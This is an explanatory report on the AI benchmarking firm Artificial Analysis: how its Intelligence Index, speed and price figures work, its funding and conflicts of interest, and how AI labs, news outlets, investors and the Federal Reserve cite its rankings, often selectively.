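# How AI labs, the press and investors cite Artificial Analysis

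## What Artificial Analysis measures and who pays it

Artificial Analysis is a San Francisco company that tests AI models and publishes rankings on a free website. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index, a single number meant to sum up how capable a language model is. It also measures how fast models respond and what they cost to use. AI labs quote these figures when they release a model, and newspapers, banks and central banks quote them too. Artificial Analysis says it covers more than 500 models and more than 100 companies that host them.

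Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, founded Artificial Analysis. Both are former consultants. AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis*, a short company profile, traces the project to 2023, when Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and had to pick a model for each step. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a long podcast interview with both founders, Hill-Smith recalled that almost nobody was testing all the models independently, let alone weighing their accuracy against speed and price. The two built a comparison site for their own use and put it online in January 2024 while keeping their other work. Two years later the company had just over 20 staff.

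They had noticed that labs reported their own scores, each under conditions of its own choosing. Hill-Smith's example is Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google announced that the model had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. According to Google's technical report, the model earned that score by reasoning through each question 32 times and taking the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. Smaller choices, such as how a tester extracts the answer from a model's reply or how many times the test runs, can also decide which lab comes out ahead when only a few points separate them. So Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, in the same way for every model.

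### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) released the current version of its Index, version 5, on October 27, 2026. The Index uses nine tests across four areas, and each area is worth a quarter of the score.

| Area | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% | Yes |
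| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes that a software project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | No |
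| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer rather than guess | 15% | Yes, mostly |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard exam questions | 10% | No |

The Index is a weighted average of test scores. If a model gains ten points on FrontierCode 2.0, its Index score rises by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. At launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on AutomationBench-AA, 78%, but because that test has a weight of 5%, the result contributed only 3.9 points to the model's total of 50.

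Two of the tests need conversion first. AA-Omniscience enters the Index as two numbers, accuracy (10%) and how often a model avoids making up an answer when it doesn't know one (5%). AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based mostly on comparing models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50 out of 100. A gain of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points to the Index.

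AI models do much of the grading. The judges for AA-Briefcase are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which also have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses a panel from three labs to limit any bias toward a judge's own model family, though a single judge from the panel decides each check.

When version 5 of the Index launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company aimed for a margin of plus or minus one point at 95% confidence on an earlier version. If version 5 is about as precise, the gap between the top two could be due to measurement error. The score is an average of nine tests. Opus 5.5 came first on three of them, and five other models led the remaining six.

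A score also applies to a model only at a particular effort setting. Labs let users choose how much effort a model spends on a problem. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

### Speed, price and cost per task

Many citations of Artificial Analysis concern speed or price rather than intelligence, and the definitions of those measures have changed.

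Output speed is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a user receives per second. Until November 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis measured it from the arrival of the first token. It now measures from when the user sends the request, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that waits ten seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens in another ten would have a speed of 100 tokens per second under the old rule and 50 under the new one. Artificial Analysis now publishes an average over several kinds of work during the past five days, with tests every six hours from one Google data center region in the US. The company acknowledges that this location may favor some hosts over others.

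Labs charge different rates for input (the text a user sends), output (the text the model writes) and cached input (repeated input that the host has stored). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* blends these rates into one price, using seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. In 2025 the company used three parts input to one part output. If a model charged $0.10 per million tokens for cached input, $1 for fresh input and $5 for output, its blended price would be $2.00 under the old ratio and $0.77 under the new one, even though customers would pay the same rates.

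Cost per task is the more useful figure for most buyers because it accounts for how many tokens a model uses. It is the average cost of one task in the Intelligence Index, using the Index's own weights. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes at length. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an example from September, under the previous version of the Index. Google's model used 62,000 output tokens per task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, yet cost $1.99 per task to Astra's $3.26. Google's model was cheaper only because of a 50% launch discount, without which it would have cost $3.98 per task. Anyone quoting the comparison needs to specify whether the price includes the discount.

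Among the ten highest scorers in version 5, the most expensive model costs more than 13 times as much per task as the cheapest. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost, $1.27 against $10.04.

### Where the money comes from

The public site is free, and the founders describe two main groups of paying customers. The first is businesses deciding which AI to use. Artificial Analysis' current price list, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, offers a single seat with data exports and industry reports for $417 a month. A custom-priced plan for large organizations adds workshops, strategy advice and custom benchmarking.

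The second group is companies that build AI, which is awkward because Artificial Analysis tests their products privately for a fee while ranking them in public. *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) advertised a service called "AI Launch Support" with the line "Strengthen your AI launch with trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". The same page invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" with subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter. On an undated services page, Artificial Analysis also asks model labs to get in touch about private benchmarking and launch support. The current price list mentions custom benchmarking but not launch support, which may only mean that the company sells it separately.

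It is unknown how much of Artificial Analysis's income comes from labs. Its service pages give no revenue figures, and the logos on them show who has publicly cited the company, not who its clients are. But Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena, a rival ranking based on public votes, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations.

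Artificial Analysis has also launched tests together with companies whose models it ranks:

- Google DeepMind created the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, 200 private tasks involving drawings, schematics and scans, which Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) introduced in November.
- IBM supplied the original for ITBench-AA, a test of diagnosing faults in computer systems that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in May. The announcement on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, describes it as a partnership.
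- IBM and NVIDIA advise on the scope and method of a cybersecurity ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September. NVIDIA also made one of the six tests in Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1*, a separate ranking.

None of these tests counts toward the Intelligence Index, and the results didn't obviously favor the partners. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on Google DeepMind's benchmark with 57%, three points ahead of Google's best model, and Claude Opus 4.7 led ITBench-AA at launch. This is fairly weak evidence of independence, since a partner can benefit from deciding what gets tested even when it doesn't win.

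Artificial Analysis names eight investors: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Shawn Wang and Charlie Songhurst. At least five of them have held posts at companies with models in the ranking. Friedman and Gross, who led the seed funding, both joined Meta in 2025 to work on AI, and Songhurst joined Meta's board the same year. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Ng helped found Google's Brain research team and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Rauch's company, Vercel, contributed a private test to the cybersecurity ranking. The list doesn't give the size or date of any stake, and a small early investment would give its owner little say over how Artificial Analysis scores models.

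### The conflict of interest and the founders' reply

Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, sets the weights, picks which models its charts show by default and decides when to publish. The labs it judges are also potential clients, partners in new tests and sources of early access to unreleased models, as xAI was with Grok 4. No lab is known to have bought a score, but the company could come to favor its best customers without anyone intending it, by keeping a test on which a client does well or dropping one on which a client does badly.

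When the top models are one point apart, such choices could decide which one leads. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode 2.0 and lost by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving one percentage point of weight from the first test to the second would narrow the gap between them by 0.08 points, so moving 12 or 13 would erase a one-point lead. A change that large would be hard to make quietly, but a new version of the Index replaces whole tests at once, and reasonable people could defend many different sets of weights.

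The founders respond that independence is the only thing they have to sell. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith told Latent Space, and Cameron said that customers can't pay for better results. Under Artificial Analysis's written policy, providers cannot pay for results, changes in method or a listing. Hill-Smith added that the labs want a fair referee because each needs to believe that its competitors can't manipulate the numbers. The founders say they are comfortable doing joint benchmarks "with the right disclosure", and the company named its partners in the cases above.

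The interview was friendly. Its host, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, helped publicize the site in 2024 and is one of the eight backers.

The company also describes a "mystery shopper" policy. When a lab supplies a private connection for testing, the model behind it might differ from the one the public gets, so Artificial Analysis repeats the tests through accounts that the lab can't trace to it. Its rules for speed measurements forbid hosts from detecting its traffic, sending that traffic to reserved hardware or serving it a different version of the model. If a host breaks these rules, the company can withhold the results, remove the host from its rankings or name it publicly.

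These rules are sensible, and stricter than a lab would follow in its own reporting. They protect Artificial Analysis from cheating by the companies it tests, but readers have only its policy and its word that it doesn't favor clients.

Outsiders can check some of this. The company publishes the weight it gives each test and many of its prompts, and the software that runs models through several of the tests is open source. Four of the nine tests, which carry 40% of the weight, are public, so anyone willing to pay for the computing can rerun them. Speed and price are easier to check, since that takes only an ordinary account with the model's host.

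The other 60% of the Index uses questions or answers that Artificial Analysis or its partners keep private. This is reasonable, because labs can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, and the scores then mean little. The company releases samples, including a small version of AA-Briefcase and a public subset of AA-Omniscience. Outsiders can use these to judge whether the questions are good, but not to confirm a particular model's score on the full test.

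## What the labs' launch documents say

Labs can choose from dozens of Artificial Analysis figures to quote in their launch documents (the blog posts, model cards and press releases published with a new model). MiniMax quoted its overall rank, xAI quoted its performance for the price, and Anthropic and DeepSeek each quoted a result from a single test. Alibaba promoted its overall rank in May 2026, then left Artificial Analysis out of the release for its next flagship model in August.

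Where Artificial Analysis published its own figure, the labs' figures match it closely. The weak points are the claims labs base on the figures and the results they omit.

### Overall rank

MiniMax, a Chinese lab, released its M2 model in October 2025 and let anyone download the trained parameters. On the model card, MiniMax cited Artificial Analysis for the claim that M2's composite score "ranks #1 among open-source models globally". The card also included a table of results for M2 and seven rivals on the ten tests that then made up the Intelligence Index. M2 scored 61 overall, behind two closed models, GPT-5 (69) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), and just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (60).

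According to a note under the table, MiniMax copied its rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis's website, while its own scores are "aligned with" Artificial Analysis's published method. This vague wording probably means that MiniMax ran the tests on M2 itself. If so, one column of the table holds a lab's own results and the other seven hold independent ones, all under the label "AA". A lab that follows a published method has less room to inflate its scores than one that invents its own, but it still decides which run to report.

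Artificial Analysis also tested M2 and announced "a new all-time-high Intelligence Index score for an open weights model" in *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). This confirms M2's rank among open models, but not its exact score of 61. A difference of a point or two wouldn't have changed the order, because the next-best open model in MiniMax's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 57.

The rank is a less reliable guide to general intelligence, which is what MiniMax cited it for. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than M2 on seven of the ten tests. M2 came out ahead overall mainly because of τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer service simulation, where it scored 87 to DeepSeek's 34. The totals match a plain average of the ten tests, so that 53-point gap was worth 5.3 points in the total. Without that test, DeepSeek would have been ahead by about a point. Artificial Analysis warned in its announcement that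 M2 might do worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B on some general tasks.

The announcement also said that M2 used 120 million tokens to complete the Index, tied with Grok 4 for the most of any model. MiniMax promoted M2 as cheap to run but didn't mention the token count. M2 still cost much less to run than many leading models, but its verbosity offset part of the saving from its low price per token.

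Alibaba made a similar claim the following May. *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026), an Alibaba Cloud press release for a conference in Singapore, says that Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth in the world and first among Chinese models on the Intelligence Index, with 56.6 points. It also describes the model as competitive with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Artificial Analysis wrote on X that Alibaba was closer to the frontier than ever but "still trails models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google". The press release didn't include that caveat. traeai's *Qwen3.7-Max just landed at 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* shows that Qwen's own account did quote the post under its announcement of the score.

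Qwen's account added that the new model "hallucinates less". This was true in a sense, but *Qwen3.7-Max, China’s latest top model* attributes it partly to the model declining to answer simple factual questions more often than before. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test, fell by 7.6 percentage points. For some users that is a good trade, since a refusal does less harm than an invented answer, but the lower accuracy is still a drawback, and the post didn't mention it.

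### Price for performance

xAI cited Artificial Analysis for value. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), a launch post from September 2025, the company claimed a state-of-the-art "price-to-intelligence ratio", as "verified by an independent review from Artificial Analysis". A chart plotted each model's Index score against the cost of running the Index on it.

A model can have a good ratio of score to cost without being at the frontier. Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $50 to run through the Index, while another scores 70 and costs $500. The first has a much better ratio but is the weaker model. xAI was careful to claim the ratio rather than the top score. But in the sentence before, it wrote that Grok 4 Fast could match Grok 4 on frontier benchmarks at a 98% lower price, a figure xAI calculated from its own tests and prices. A reader could easily assume that Artificial Analysis had verified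 that too.

xAI also cited LMArena, the ranking by public votes now called Arena. Grok 4 Fast came first there for search, 17 points ahead of OpenAI's o3-search, and eighth for text. xAI softened the eighth place by adding that every other model of comparable size ranked 18th or lower. So the post contains two outside rankings, each with the comparison that best suited a small, cheap model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) cited Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, a separate score for programming, to support its claim of "state-of-the-art intelligence at half the cost of competitive frontier coding models". It also described the main Index as a weighted average of ten tests run by "an external party".

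On the main Index, whether GPT-5.5 was cheaper depended on the rival. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting for a quarter of the cost, about $1,200 against $4,800. OpenAI claimed a smaller saving, of half, for coding. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the same score for about $900. GPT-5.5 also cost around 20% more to run through the Index than its predecessor, because a higher price per token outweighed a 40% cut in the number of tokens. OpenAI told readers that the new model had a higher price and used fewer tokens, but not how the two changes together affected the cost of running the Index.

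### A single test

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Models with web access and a command line complete 220 tasks, such as preparing a presentation, and receive an Elo rating.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it put this test near the top of its announcement. Opus 4.6 was around 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2, the next-best model from another lab, and 190 ahead of Anthropic's own previous model. A 144-point lead means the judge would prefer Opus 4.6's work to GPT-5.2's about 70% of the time.

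Artificial Analysis (2026) published almost the same gap on February 5 and also found that Opus 4.6 was the most expensive model it had yet run on GDPval-AA. The model used 30–60% more tokens than its predecessor at the same price per token. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's deeper thinking could add cost on simple problems, but did not say how much.

Anthropic cited one test rather than the whole Index. Artificial Analysis was still running the other tests, so there was no overall score yet.

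DeepSeek's case is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), a page for developers using the model through NVIDIA, reproduces DeepSeek's results table. One of the table's 22 rows is GDPval-AA, with scores of 1554 for V4-Pro and 1395 for the smaller V4-Flash. Apart from the "AA" in the test's name, the page doesn't mention Artificial Analysis or explain who ran the test.

Artificial Analysis probably produced the ratings. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), published the day after the release, lists the same 1554 for V4-Pro and 1388 for V4-Flash. A lab would struggle to produce a matching rating alone, since the rating depends on comparisons with other models' work. Elo ratings shift as new comparisons come in, which could explain the seven-point difference for V4-Flash.

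DeepSeek's V4-Pro led all open-weights models on GDPval-AA, but only by a slim 19 points over Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which amounts to winning about 53% of comparisons between the two. On the Intelligence Index it scored 52, second among open-weights models to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which scored 54. DeepSeek's table includes GDPval-AA but not the Intelligence Index.

DeepSeek may have left out its overall rank simply because it doesn't use composite scores, although the omission looks selective. The other 21 rows are also individual tests, and no DeepSeek document citing the overall rank has turned up, even from 2025, when its R1 models led the open-weights ranking. If DeepSeek had been choosing its evidence by rank alone, it would probably have cited the ranking then.

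Alibaba has advertised results on single tests as well. According to a repost on traeai, Qwen's X account announced that Qwen3.7-Max had come third on ITBench-AA, the test of diagnosing computer faults that Artificial Analysis launched with IBM. A result like this can be more useful to a buyer than the Index if the test resembles the buyer's own work. Single tests also give labs more results to choose from, since a model that ranks fifth overall may well rank third or first on one of them.

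### Early access

Artificial Analysis had early access to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and announced it as the new leader on its Index, with a score of 73 on the version then in use. With early access, an independent result can be ready on launch day, when most people are paying attention. Without it, a lab might have to rely on whichever tests finish first.

The arrangement gives labs some leverage over Artificial Analysis, which gains attention from having results early. A lab could withhold its next model after a harsh review, or grant access only when it expects a good score. Artificial Analysis has also advertised paid launch support, though nothing public connects that service to the launches described here.

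Google's launches in 2026 suggest that early access hasn't stopped Artificial Analysis from publishing bad news. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) disclosed that Google DeepMind had provided the model before release. The headline was flattering, "The new leader in intelligence versus speed", and the model scored 55, nine points more than Gemini 3 Flash. But just below the headline, Artificial Analysis reported that the new model cost five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. This was a serious drawback because Flash models are supposed to be the cheap ones.

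Two months later Artificial Analysis again had access to Google models before release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash was no more intelligent than Gemini 3.5 Flash and scored three points lower on HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, though it took less than half as long per task. So its May finding about cost doesn't seem to have lost the company its access. But two launches by one lab can't rule out subtler effects, such as a kinder headline, and a lab that refused access after a bad review probably wouldn't announce it.

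### Do labs cite only good results?

Alibaba offers the best comparison, because it launched three flagship models within about seven months and they ranked differently.

| Model | Intelligence Index result | What Alibaba cited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, January 2026 | 40, behind three Chinese rivals | No citation found |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 56.6, first among Chinese models | Score and rank |
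| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | 56, one point behind Kimi K3 | Arena ranks only |

The August score comes from a revised Index on which Qwen3.7-Max scored only 46, so Qwen3.8-Max was a large improvement rather than a slight decline.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's January result was poor for a flagship. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), it trailed DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, which both scored 42, and Kimi K2.5, which scored 47. All three had open weights, while Alibaba kept its model closed.

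In August, Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in Arena for text, second for vision and fourth for frontend code, meaning the visible part of websites and apps. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba also said the model narrowly beat Kimi K3 on key benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, by a margin small enough to be measurement error. It was also 25% cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

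So Alibaba cited the Index only when it ranked first among Chinese labs. This is consistent with selective citation, but Artificial Analysis may not have finished testing Qwen3.8-Max when Alibaba wrote its release. Alibaba also advertised being fifth in Arena, so it doesn't insist on first place. And it didn't mention a favorable result on GDPval-AA, where The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8-Max gained 468 points on its predecessor and overtook Kimi K3, trailing only Claude Opus 5.

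OpenAI also left out a good result when it launched GPT-5.5. It reported its own GDPval scores but not GDPval-AA, on which Artificial Analysis ranked the model first, about 30 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. So a missing citation in a launch document doesn't mean the result was bad.

Alibaba doesn't mention Artificial Analysis in the business reviews of two results announcements to investors, or in the summary of the March quarter on its website (Alibaba, 2026). The review in Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) cites the research firms Gartner and IDC on the company's cloud business and reports a billion downloads for its Qwen models. The review in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites a third firm, Omdia, on the company's share of China's AI cloud market, and describes its new models as "delivering top-tier performance" with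 no outside source. Alibaba evidently likes outside rankings, but for investors it has preferred market share and downloads to model scores.

Selective citation is most visible in the launches that mentioned Artificial Analysis. MiniMax left out its token use, Anthropic left out the cost of running GDPval-AA, and OpenAI left out the cheaper Gemini model. Such omissions are ordinary marketing, but a phrase like "verified by an independent review" lends Artificial Analysis's credibility to whichever findings the lab picked, and readers have to visit the Artificial Analysis site to see the others.

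It is harder to say how common any of this is, because searches for Artificial Analysis's name miss most launches that don't mention it, as well as charts where the name appears only in an image. The examples above also leave out 2026 launches by Meta, NVIDIA and Moonshot. A fairer test would take every model that Artificial Analysis ranked over six months, check whether the lab's launch page mentions Artificial Analysis, and record whether the score was available in time for the launch. If labs mostly cite favorable results, launch pages for models that led a category should mention Artificial Analysis far more often than the rest.

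## How journalists, investors and public bodies use the rankings

Reporters cover new models within hours of release and rarely have time to test them, so they use Artificial Analysis to check a lab's claims or to show where a model ranks. They generally copy the numbers correctly, but they sometimes use them to support claims about things the numbers don't measure.

The chip company Cerebras cited Artificial Analysis to investors when it went public in 2026, and a stockbroker used the rankings to recommend MiniMax. A governor of the US Federal Reserve quoted the Intelligence Index in 2025, but two later Fed publications on AI did not use it.

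### Coverage of MiniMax-M2

When MiniMax launched M2 in October 2025 as the top open model on the Intelligence Index, three outlets treated the ranking very differently.

VentureBeat, a US technology news site, reported M2's rank, its score of 61 and the version of the Index, and credited all three to Artificial Analysis. It also wrote that M2 was "following closely behind" GPT-5 and Grok 4. That description was generous, since GPT-5 scored 69 and led M2 by twice as much as M2 led the next open model.

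VentureBeat also seems to have mixed up two sets of results that MiniMax published, one on tests of its own choosing and one that followed Artificial Analysis's method. It reported MiniMax's own scores on three tests of web search and tool use, and described them as "following the Artificial Analysis methodology". But two of the three, BrowseComp and FinSearchComp, weren't in the Index. On the third, τ²-Bench, VentureBeat gave M2 a score of 77.2, whereas M2 scored 87 on the part of that test that the Index used.

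VentureBeat wrote that M2 produced "longer, more explicit reasoning traces" and that its efficient design kept costs favorable, but didn't say how many tokens the model used. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called M2 "notably verbose" and reported that it had used 120 million tokens on the tests. The article also gave the scores of the models just above and below M2, so readers could see the gap to GPT-5.

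Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis. The article called Artificial Analysis an "independent evaluator" without mentioning this. The connection gives DeepLearning.AI a reason to promote Artificial Analysis rather than MiniMax, so it doesn't undermine the criticism of M2, but the article should have disclosed it.

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, left the ranking out. Its short report repeated the claims that M2 ran twice as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8% of the cost. The 8% matches the ratio of the models' output prices, which were $1.20 per million tokens for M2 and $15 for Claude. If M2 needed twice as many tokens to do the same job, its output would cost 16% as much as Claude's. That is still cheap, but TechNode didn't tell its readers that token use was an issue.

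Of the three outlets, only DeepLearning.AI passed on both the rank and the token count from Artificial Analysis's announcement.

### Checking, ranking and comparing models

VentureBeat had used Artificial Analysis to confirm a lab's claims a month earlier, when xAI released Grok 4 Fast. xAI said the model came close to Grok 4's benchmark scores while using about 40% fewer thinking tokens, which a model generates to reason before it answers. VentureBeat wrote that "independent evaluators back up these claims." Its first evidence was Artificial Analysis's finding that Grok 4 Fast was up to 64 times cheaper per token than OpenAI's o3 had been at launch.

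That figure compares list prices, so anyone could calculate it without running either model. Grok 4 Fast cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, or $0.275 with the three-to-one blend that Artificial Analysis used at the time. OpenAI had launched o3 at $10 and $40, or $17.50 blended, which is 64 times as much. The figure doesn't show that Grok 4 Fast performs like Grok 4, or that it uses fewer tokens.

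VentureBeat also cited a chart from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that plotted models' scores on a science exam against their cost. The chart was better evidence because it included performance, but it didn't cover token use either.

Later, the same article used Artificial Analysis well. xAI hadn't published full speed figures for Grok 4 Fast, so VentureBeat reported Artificial Analysis's measurement of 227 tokens per second. The model came third, behind one from OpenAI and one from Google.

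Other reporters use the Index to show where a new model stands. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) first reported xAI's own results, which were hard to sum up because Grok 4.5 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by one point on one coding test and by 17 on another. The next day, The Decoder added Artificial Analysis's results at the top of the article. Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Index, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3. It cost $0.31 per task, about a fifth as much as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored lower.

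The Decoder also reported a weakness that the ranking did not show. On AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test, Grok 4.5 had an accuracy of 52%, up from 35% for its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that a model fails to get right, so wrong answers rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, compared models' scores with their sizes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while DeepSeek's has 1.7 trillion, about 63 times as many. Willison called the smaller model "truly astonishing".

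Size matters because a small model needs less memory, and Willison has since run this one on a laptop. But size is a poor guide to cost. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (MiniMax-M2 uses 10 billion of its 230 billion), so a 63-fold difference in size overstates the difference in computing needed. A buyer would do better to compare cost per task, as The Decoder did.

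### Selling and recommending shares

Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that run AI models very quickly. In May 2026 it sold 30 million shares to the public at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion before fees. The company claimed to have "the fastest inference platform on the market, as benchmarked by Artificial Analysis" in the *Prospectus Summary* of an earlier version of the sale document. Inference means running a trained model.

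Cerebras used this to argue that it could grow. It cited a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the AI infrastructure market would grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029, and said that its speed and its record in training models left it well placed to benefit. Artificial Analysis's tests can show that Cerebras is fast on the models it hosts, but not how many customers will pay extra for speed or whether Cerebras will profit from them.

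In the summary, Cerebras also claimed to be up to 15 times faster than leading systems built on GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use. It cited benchmarks on "leading open-source models" but did not say who had run them. An investor could easily assume that Artificial Analysis had measured this difference too.

In its final prospectus, dated May 13, Cerebras listed Artificial Analysis among nine industry sources. For seven, it gave the title and date of a specific report. For Artificial Analysis it gave only the company's name, so an investor couldn't tell from the list which tests Cerebras meant or when they took place. The missing date matters because speed rankings change whenever a host upgrades its systems, and Artificial Analysis bases its published speeds on only the last few days of tests.

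Cerebras didn't say in its section on market data whether it had paid Artificial Analysis or commissioned any tests. It's reasonable to ask, because Artificial Analysis sells private benchmarking to companies whose products it ranks, but the omission isn't evidence that Cerebras was a customer.

MiniMax was more cautious than Cerebras when it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. In October 2025 it had promoted its M2 model as first among open models. Two months later, the summary of its draft prospectus described M2 as "engineered for elite performance in coding and agentic tasks" but gave no rank for it. MiniMax also called its speech model "widely recognized" as a top performer, without saying by whom. It did cite the research firm IDC on the effect of AI on the world economy. Alibaba was similarly cautious in its announcements to investors.

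One likely reason is that M2's rank was out of date, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken M2 among open models in November. Companies can also face legal claims over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a vague description is safer than a rank that might change before the shares go on sale.

Six months later, a stockbroker made the case for MiniMax with the rankings that the company had left out. CMB International's *Minimax Group (100 HK)* (2026), a research note dated June 10, advised clients to buy the shares. Its analysts cited Artificial Analysis for several claims:

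- MiniMax's models ranked in the top 15 for text, video and speech.
- Its new M3 model was in the top ten on the Intelligence Index and second among models from Chinese companies.
- M3 was in the "most attractive quadrant" of a chart comparing intelligence with cost, meaning that it scored well and cost little to run.

The first of these only weakly supports the analysts' claim of "strong competitive moats", since up to 14 models could be ahead of MiniMax's in each category. M3's place on the Index is more impressive. Whether a model falls in the quadrant depends partly on where Artificial Analysis draws the lines on its chart.

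The analysts valued MiniMax at about $22.8 billion, or 80 times the $285 million in revenue they expected for 2026. This was roughly a fifth more than the company's market value at the time. They acknowledged that the multiple was higher than at similar companies, and justified it by MiniMax's fast growth, its strength across text, video and speech, and its low running costs. Artificial Analysis was their main outside evidence for MiniMax's strength in those three areas and its low running costs.

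So the rankings helped to justify the price, but the analysts didn't say by how much. They valued the company at 80 times its revenue of $285 million. If the strengths that Artificial Analysis measured accounted for ten of those 80 multiples, for example, they would have added $2.85 billion to the valuation. But the case could also have rested mostly on growth, since the analysts expected revenue to rise to $1.75 billion by 2028.

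A rank is a weak basis for such a long forecast. The analysts used rankings from June 8, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had both released upgraded models by the end of August. The note did warn that MiniMax would have to keep innovating to hold its position.

### The Federal Reserve and the company's list

Artificial Analysis displays 14 names on its website under the heading "Publicly referenced by the leading AI labs, publications, and institutions". Eight are companies whose models, chips or hosting it tests. The others are Bloomberg, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, J.P. Morgan and the Federal Reserve.

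The list has no links or dates, so a reader can't tell from it whether the Financial Times built an article around the Index or mentioned it once, or what J.P. Morgan used and for which clients. For the four news organizations and the bank, the list is only the company's own claim.

Artificial Analysis also uses the list as advertising. Its year-end report (Artificial Analysis, 2025) printed a similar list of "entities that have publicly referenced" it next to a description of its services. Co-founder George Cameron also mentioned in a talk that NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google had cited the company when they released models, according to Conffab's summary, *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Each citation, however minor, therefore makes Artificial Analysis look more authoritative to the next lab or journalist who considers quoting it.

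In July 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published a speech to economists in which Governor Lisa Cook cited the Intelligence Index. She said that, according to the index, the highest scores on intelligence tests had "almost doubled over the past 12 months". She added that the lab with the best model had changed six times in half a year. She used both facts to argue that AI was improving quickly amid fierce competition and would spread through the economy as electricity had.

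A doubled score doesn't mean models became twice as capable. The same improvement might raise a model's score from 20 to 40 on hard tests and from 80 to 90 on easy ones. Some of the six changes of leader may also have been within measurement error. Neither problem affects Cook's broader point, which needed only evidence of fast progress and close competition.

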